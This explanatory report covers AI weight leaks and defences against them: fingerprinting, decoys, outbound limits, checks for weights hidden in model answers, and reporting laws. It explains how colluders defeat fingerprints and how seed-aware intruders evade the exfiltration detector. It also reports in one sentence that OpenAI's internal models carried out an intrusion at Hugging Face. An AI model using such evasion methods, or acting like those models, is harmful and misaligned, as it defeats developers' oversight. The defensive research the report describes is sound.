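An exposed secret can't be a strong predictor of a leak if most companies have one. Suppose that two in every 100 AI companies leak their weights in a given year, an invented figure, and that 65 of the 100 have an exposed secret, the rate Wiz found. Even if both leaks happen at companies with exposed secrets, that is two in 65, so knowing about the secret raises the estimated risk from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

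If a share *s* of companies have a warning sign, finding it at one of them can multiply that company's estimated risk of a leak by at most 1/*s*. This limit is about 1.5 for a sign present at 65 per cent of companies and 20 for one present at 5 per cent, regardless of the number of leaks.

So a narrower sign could be much more informative. An exposed credential that gives access to a company's private weights is rarer than an exposed secret of any kind, though Wiz did not publish how many companies had one. If five of the 100 invented companies did, and both leaks came from those five, finding such a credential would raise a company's estimated risk from 2 to 40 per cent. That is the best case, and the sign would be useless if leaks mostly came from recipients instead.

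The exposed tokens Lasso found reached 723 organisations and thousands of private models, yet nobody appears to have traced a public leak to any of them. This suggests that the great majority of exposed tokens don't lead to a public leak, at least when someone reports them. It doesn't prove that the tokens were harmless, because many organisations cancelled them as soon as Lasso got in touch, and a thief could have copied a model without anyone noticing.

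The other signs are also too common to distinguish the companies that will leak from the rest. Almost every large developer uses contractors, and people try to obtain every well-known model. A developer needs something it can count, such as the number of outside staff who can read the weights. It is reasonable to give most contractors no such access, since they can do their work by sending requests to the model.

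A company could measure how long a working key to its weights stays public and set a limit of one day. That limit is realistic, since Meta, Google and Microsoft cancelled their tokens within a day of Lasso's warning. However, the time should be counted from when the key becomes public, and a company may not find out until much later. Many companies would exceed the limit without ever losing a model, but even a large number of these false alarms would be tolerable because replacing a key usually takes minutes.

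## Experiments on detecting and tracing copied weights

Even if a company overlooks an exposed key, it can still plant decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, limit how much data leaves its machines, and mark each copy of a model so that it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. The marks help only after a leak, but they stay in the files after the developer shares them.

### How a recipient fingerprint works

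The developer gives each recipient a code, such as a string of 48 ones and zeros, and keeps a list of who has which. Before sending a copy, it changes a small part of the weights to store the recipient's code, and the model still works almost as well as before. If a copy turns up in public, the developer reads the code from the weights and looks for the closest match on its list.

The developer first has to find the copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is hard to track where openly available models go and who uses them. If the developer has the leaked files, it can compare them with its private original. If somebody is running the model behind a website, the developer can send it secret prompts and study the answers.

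Some image models can be marked so that a single picture is enough to identify the copy that made it. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, marked Stable Diffusion 2, a later version of the model NovelAI had built on. They altered its decoder, the final stage, which produces the picture. They then read about 99.5 per cent of the bits correctly in 32,000 pictures from copies with 32 different 48-bit codes. When they counted a match as at least 41 bits agreeing, they found every true match and no false ones in about a million comparisons. With 10,000 simulated users, they still traced nearly every picture to the right copy.

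A false match could lead a developer to accuse an innocent researcher. If an unmarked picture yields random bits, it has about a 1 in 3.2 million chance of matching any one code. But a developer with 10,000 recipients compares the picture with 10,000 codes, so the chance of matching somebody rises to about 0.3 per cent. The developer would be wise to check that several pictures match the same code before naming anyone.

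*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports similar results for five language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a marked copy, secret phrases activate particular experts, and the pattern of activated experts identifies the recipient's code. The developer trains the parts that carry the codes only once and can then assemble each new copy in seconds. That training took one to two hours for the two models the researchers timed.

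The researchers simulated up to 10,000 recipients and traced every copy correctly from its files. They also recovered 234 of 240 codes in full from text answers alone, and the unmarked originals produced no false matches. The marked copies kept an average of 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on four tests of ability. But one model's score on programming tasks fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent, which a paying customer might notice.

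### What happens to the mark when someone changes the model

Quantisation did little damage to the codes in these tests. Miqu's leaked files nominally used two, four and five bits per number. With the mixture-of-experts scheme, comparing the quantised files with the original still recovered the full code at four bits, and even at two bits for two of the three quantisation methods. From the model's answers alone, at least 84 per cent of each code's positions could be read correctly at four bits.

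Further training weakens some marks. After 10,000 training steps, Fei and colleagues could still read more than 90 per cent of the 48 bits, which is enough for a match. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of mark, a secret question that the model learns to answer in an unusual way. They put up to 24,576 of these questions into one copy of Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained marked models on the data behind Stanford's Alpaca. A model with 1,024 questions still gave the secret answer to 77 per cent of them, and a model with 8,192 did so for just over 60 per cent. Either rate is more than sufficient to identify a copy, because a developer needs only enough secret answers to rule out chance.

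It is harder to judge whether a mark would survive merging, because each merge dilutes the leaked weights. But according to Fei and colleagues, people who customise image models mostly leave the decoder unchanged. A mark in the decoder would survive any merge that kept that part of the model.

A mark can also record where a copy came from instead of who received it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a language model to record the time and place of copying. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and they read it back without error after a short round of further training. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

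This evidence is weakest on deliberate attempts to remove the marks. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent schemes for proving who owns a model, and the models remained useful afterwards. All these figures come from laboratories, where the same researchers usually designed the mark and chose the attacks. The figures are probably a fair guide to cases involving a careless leaker, but a much worse guide to those involving a determined thief.

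### Recipients who compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ, and the differences come from the marks. If they average the two copies, they get a working model whose mark matches neither of theirs.

Two random 48-bit codes agree on about 24 bits, and averaging the models preserves those. Each of the other 24 becomes roughly random, so about half of them match either person's code. In total, about 36 bits match, or 75 per cent, well short of the 41 needed. Fei and colleagues measured almost exactly this proportion. With a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000, they linked the averaged model to a given colluder less than half the time.

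Their remedy makes averaging ruin the model. They rearrange and rescale some of the weights differently in each copy, and these changes cancel out as long as the copy isn't combined with another. When two people average their copies, the changes no longer cancel. A standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones then rose from about 24 to nearly 80.

Another approach is to give recipients overlapping marks. The Llama-3.1 researchers proposed assigning each secret question at random to about 24 per cent of the copies. Suppose there are 2,048 questions and three recipients collude. They can refuse to answer any question on which their copies give different answers, but about 29 questions (2,048 × 0.243³) will be in all three copies, and comparing answers won't reveal those. An innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of those 29. In simulations with 2,048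 recipients, this method identified at least one of three colluders almost every time.

Larger groups of colluders are much harder to trace. The researchers' proof guarantees success against five colluders only with roughly 770 times as many questions as against three. With its standard codes and 10,000 recipients, the mixture-of-experts scheme reliably traced averages of up to five copies. Codes with fewer positions but 16 possible symbols in each, instead of four, raised the limit to 20. The weakest codes tested failed with averages of just two.

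### Whether marks deter anyone

*BlackCATT* (2026), which deals with models that several participants train together, argues that even an imperfect mark can deter colluders because they cannot reliably estimate their chance of getting caught. If so, the benefit could be large. For example, if marks halved each recipient's chance of leaking a model from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 independent recipients would fall from 63 to about 39 per cent. But a laboratory detection rate does not measure how people behave when they know about the mark.

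Neither Miqu's watermark nor llamanon's personal download link prevented a leak, though Mistral's customer may never have told its staff about the watermark. A watermark can't deter people who don't know about it, so a developer that wants to deter leaks should tell everyone who can open the files that they are marked.

Even a perfect match identifies the leaked copy but does not show who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) describes a scheme for sharing models that monitor interference with satellite navigation. The scheme cannot establish whether a copy leaked from the recipient or from the server that issued it, so an accused customer could blame the developer. If twenty employees share one copy, the mark identifies only their employer.

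### How long copying takes under an outbound limit

A developer can cap how much data leaves the machines holding its weights each day. The days needed to copy a model then equal the file size divided by the daily cap.

| Model files | 1 GB a day | 10 GB a day | 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2 GB | 2 days | under a day | under a day |
| Largest LLaMA, 130 GB | 130 days | 13 days | 1.3 days |
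| Llama 3.1 405B, 820 GB | 820 days | 82 days | 8.2 days |

Compression shortens these times, so a developer should treat them as upper limits.

The cap can't be set lower than ordinary traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, the total is 3,000 gigabytes a day, enough for 23 copies of the largest LLaMA model. A cap on the whole service would therefore do little to protect a model of that size. It works better on a storage server that doesn't serve customers, provided that the company's own machines can still load the weights.

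Delaying a thief with a cap also helps little without good monitoring. In their calculations, Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief who needs 82 days has an 8 per cent chance of getting caught. At 5 per cent per day, the chance is over 98 per cent. Neither daily rate was measured.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

An intruder who controls the server that runs a model may be unable to send out files, but could still hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to users by choosing between equally plausible words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this.

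A language model chooses each token using random numbers, which a computer can reproduce from a starting number called a seed. To check the model's output, a second, trusted machine repeats the calculation with the same seed and compares the tokens. Even without tampering, the tokens sometimes differ, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The check therefore flags tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain.

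On Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An intruder could copy out the weights in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. They report a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent in one place and of 0.01 per cent in another. A million honestly generated tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

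Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a check runs continuously. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier check classed as dangerous. Within 250 responses, the rule raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest streams. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

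The paper's own method accumulates evidence across responses. A score starts at 1, rises when a response contains a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding, and otherwise falls or stays the same. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long the check runs, provided the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

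In simulations with four models, the new method raised no false alarms. It caught every intruder who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch, and on Qwen3-30B the method never caught them at any speed tested. The fastest of these leaks carried only about 0.03 bits per token, so moving the largest LLaMA would take some 34 trillion tokens. A 256-bit access key would need about 8,400. The method may stop an intruder from smuggling out the weights but miss a leaked key to the company's storage for them.

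### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is something that nobody has an honest reason to use. A company might leave an access key in its code that looks real but opens nothing, or store a file named after its next model. A single attempt to use the key or open the file is enough to raise an alarm.

If a repository contains one real key and four decoys, an intruder who picks one at random has an 80 per cent chance of setting off the alarm on the first attempt. An intruder who can tell them apart may never touch a decoy. Someone who has copied an entire repository can also open a decoy file on their own machine without the company knowing. A decoy key can still raise the alarm after it has been copied, because the intruder has to contact the company's servers to use it.

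Backup programs, virus scanners and curious employees can all trigger a decoy file by accident. Security researchers can set off a decoy key, as Lasso's team would have done if any of the tokens it found on Hugging Face and tested had been decoys. Such an alert would not mean theft, but it would show that outsiders could read the code containing the key. Many intruders are after computing power or customer data, so a decoy stored beside the weights is a more specific sign of weight theft than one in ordinary code.

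### What would have helped in each leak

NovelAI had the most to gain from a download limit. If it had limited each outside login to 500 megabytes a day, copying its two-gigabyte model would have taken four days instead of under three minutes. GitHub and Slack noticed similar thefts within two days, so NovelAI might have had time to react. But it could have set the limit only on storage it controlled, and an intruder who had got in weeks earlier could have waited it out.

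A decoy key might have caught the NovelAI intruder if they found the model by trying keys from the code, but not if the weights were in the repository. The alarm would also have had to block the login automatically, since no employee could respond within three minutes. A recipient fingerprint would have been useless because NovelAI did not give the weights to any recipients. A mark recording the time and place of copying could have shown which server the files came from, and perhaps how the intruder got in.

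None of these techniques could have distinguished llamanon from an honest researcher. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day for each recipient would have stretched the full 235-gigabyte download to nearly 24 days, so the largest model could not have leaked after six days, but every other researcher would have had to wait as long. Llamanon received the real files through an emailed link, and so had no reason to touch a decoy. A fingerprint could have identified the source afterwards, but Meta could probably do that already from the link. Meta doesn't seem to have marked copies individually, since outsiders found that the leaked files matched the ones it distributed.

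Outbound limits and decoys on Mistral's own network could not have protected the copy on the customer's network. Checking the model's answers for hidden data would not have helped either, because the employee had the model files. A fingerprint could have stayed in the customer's copy, though the mixture-of-experts scheme would not have suited Miqu, which has no separate experts. Mistral could have given each named employee a differently marked copy, but only if they didn't all need to run the model from one shared server.

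## What security experts infer, and what developers must now report

None of the three leaked models was closely guarded. NovelAI was a small company, Meta gave LLaMA to researchers on easy terms, and Mistral expected to replace Miqu. The companies with the most to fear from theft have models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and they do not intend to share them. It is debatable whether the three leaks hold any lessons for those companies.

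### Whether the leaks matter for closely guarded models

Nevo thinks these leaks teach very little. He told Rodriguez and Harris that LLaMA and Miqu were "interesting, but not interesting", and that the LLaMA leak was not a major event from a security standpoint. He is concerned with companies that badly want to keep a model private and face a well-resourced attacker. Such an attacker can break in through software flaws that nobody else has found, without waiting for a careless recipient. Stricter vetting of researchers might have protected LLaMA, but it would do nothing against that kind of break-in.

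The opposing view is that copies held by outsiders are hard to control, whatever the leaker's motive. No security researcher appears to have argued this at length about these leaks. Solaiman's February 2023 warning about sharing among approved researchers came closest, but it was about staged releases.

Nevo himself provides some of the best support. One lesson he drew from the SolarWinds hack was that a company must apply its own security standards to every organisation with any access to its systems. When Rodriguez spoke of companies whose employees all want to keep the weights private, Nevo objected to the word "all", because a company can never know that every employee wants this.

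Nevo also recommends several layers of defence, which helps explain why outside copies matter. An intruder who had to get through three independent layers, each of which fails one time in ten, would have a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, chance of success. A recipient who already has the files doesn't have to get through any of them, whether they are a 4chan user having fun or someone a foreign government has bribed.

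The two views conflict less than they seem to. The leaks are a poor guide to how likely each person is to steal the weights at a company where a thief could go to prison. They are better evidence that a developer can lose track of how many people are able to copy the weights, as Mistral may have done with its customer's staff. A developer of a guarded model can reasonably ignore the leaks when estimating how hard people will try to steal it, but not when deciding who may hold a copy.

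Thefts from guarded developers would help to show whether the three leaks were a useful warning. They would have been if most such thefts began with a contractor, supplier or customer, but misleading if most began with flaws in the developer's own network. The reported route to Mythos, through a contractor's access, fits the first pattern, but nobody is known to have taken its weights. Security testers could provide evidence sooner by starting some attempts from a supplier's account and others from the open internet, and comparing how often they reach the weights.

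Outsiders can't make this comparison from public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have good reason to keep many security details confidential, so independent auditors need access to inside information to check their claims. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could count the people outside a company who can read its weights and publish the number without helping a thief much.

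### How RAND gathered expert judgement

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

The team listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. It then defined five classes of attacker and five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class. Nevo gave rough figures for what each class could spend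 on one operation:

| Class and level | Attacker | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateur | several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | professional hacker trying many targets | several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | crime syndicate, or an insider | dozens of people, up to $1 million |
| 4 | state agency on a standard operation | hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
| 5 | leading state on a top-priority operation | thousands of people, perhaps $1 billion |

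The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. For most methods, RAND asked them to imagine an average technology company with only basic security. RAND combined the answers into a rough average, discarding any that known cases contradicted. If a class scored above 1 for a method, the matching security level had to include defences against that method.

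These scores are informed opinions, not measured rates. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Nevo recalled that some thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. He thought the evidence clearly refuted the first view and that the second was slightly overstated.

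The experts' opinions also varied widely on attacks through suppliers and on what RAND calls human intelligence, which includes bribery and planting a job candidate. These categories are the closest to the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. But the experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

### Where the three leaks fit

RAND's introduction mentions "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and cites news reports on LLaMA and Miqu. It doesn't assign either leak to a class of attacker, so any such assignment is an inference.

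NovelAI's intruder may have used an exposed credential or found a poorly protected extra copy of the weights, both of which are on RAND's list. The target was small and the files soon appeared online for free, which suggests an attacker from one of the two lowest classes. But the method of entry is unknown, so the attacker may have been more capable.

Llamanon needed almost no money or skill, and would belong in RAND's lowest class if judged by resources alone. But RAND puts insiders in the third class because they start with access, and stopping them takes about as much effort as stopping organised criminals. Approved recipients also start with access, as did the customer's employee who released Miqu. RAND's security levels also cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own machines, as in Miqu's case, although Nevo said leaks of this kind were not the report's focus.

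At the second security level, a developer keeps weights only on servers, never on local devices. Meta could no longer ensure this once the first researcher downloaded LLaMA. At the third level, authorised users can work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. A developer that releases weights as downloadable files can't meet that standard, however carefully it chooses the recipients.

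This gives developers a clear threshold, which is whether any outsider can read the complete files. Every restricted release crosses it, so developers can't use it to predict which release will leak, but it can help them decide which models are too dangerous to release this way.

Some of the techniques researchers have tested for detecting copying belong to the higher levels. RAND includes decoys at the third level and hardware limits on outgoing data at the fourth. Rinberg and colleagues designed their method of checking a model's answers for hidden weights mainly to help developers move from the third level to the fourth. The fifth level is still a distant goal. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* described protecting weights from top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

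### Methods that leak without the weights

RAND's experts assumed that a company can keep its weights in a few places and guard them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to techniques for building better models, which are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper draws on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half of whom took part separately. It lists 44 ways to obtain such techniques and defines another five security levels.

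The experts considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, to exploit human weaknesses. An employee can give away a valuable idea at a party or in a conference talk without copying any file. The main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it, but this slows research.

NovelAI's training methods leaked along with its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen technique can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the computing power, data and skill to use it. A company that tracks only copies of its weights would miss the theft of its training methods.

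### Why NovelAI is missing from the record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. The NovelAI leak seems to contradict this, but the LLaMA and Miqu leaks don't, because the people who first passed on those weights probably had permission to hold them.

Scope may explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI and risks from the most capable systems. Their definition includes image generators, so it doesn't automatically exclude NovelAI's model. But that model was a specialised anime generator from a small company, and was never among the most capable general-purpose systems.

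The word "confirmed" may also matter, because NovelAI did not mention weights in its announcement and never published an investigation showing that the intruder had taken them. Still, Anlatan's later complaints and the model's quick appearance online are strong evidence of theft. The statement is reasonable for leading general-purpose models but misleading if applied to every AI model.

No clear case appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Fireworks breach might be one, depending on what the company meant by "incomplete models". *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The "escape" in the title was from internal testing. The attack was a serious incident, but it is different from someone copying the model's weights.

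The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose the public learns of one weight theft in ten. If three had taken place, there would be a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that the public knew of none.

### What developers must report

Laws requiring developers to report incidents could make this record more complete, but the American ones cover very few leaks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their "exfiltration", counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added that condition.

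New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, including through "compromise or release of model weights". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced this with California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

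The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. The Code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce those rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

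| Rules | Models covered | When a weight leak counts | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | over 10^26 operations | if it causes death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act from 2027 | over 10^26 operations | if it causes death or bodily injury | an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | the EU's AI Office, within 5 days |

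New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

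California also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow their plan. A leak that hurt nobody could therefore lead to a penalty, even though the developer wouldn't have to report it as an incident.

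### Whether the three leaks would qualify

All three models were too small for these rules. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and Meta trained the largest LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 180 times below the American threshold and 18 times below the European one. Miqu began as Llama 2, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train. To reach the American threshold, Mistral would have had to retrain it on more than 100 times as much text as Meta used. NovelAI's two-gigabyte model was far smaller.

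If the same leaks happened to models above the thresholds, California and New York would still not require a report, because nobody has publicly linked any of the three leaks to a death or an injury. In the EU, a break-in like NovelAI's would probably count as exfiltration. The LLaMA case is less clear. Llamanon downloaded the files through a link that Meta had sent to an approved recipient, so a regulator might see the torrent as a breach of the licence rather than of Meta's security.

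Under the Code, Mistral would have been responsible for reporting the Miqu leak even though the employee took the files from the customer. The Code expects developers to watch the news for incidents and to give customers and others a clear way to report them, so Mistral would have had little excuse for missing the link on 4chan.

Most near misses fall outside all these rules. An exposed key that nobody used is not a serious incident under the Code, and in the two states even a confirmed theft of weights doesn't count as one unless someone is hurt. The unauthorised use of Mythos would not qualify as a weight incident, since nobody is known to have reached the weights. New York's original wording might have covered a few near misses, if they had provided evidence of increased risk.

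California will publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Because the definitions are so narrow, both summaries could show no weight leaks in a year when several companies lost their weights. The summaries are therefore unlikely to supply the missing figures on how often warning signs lead to leaks.
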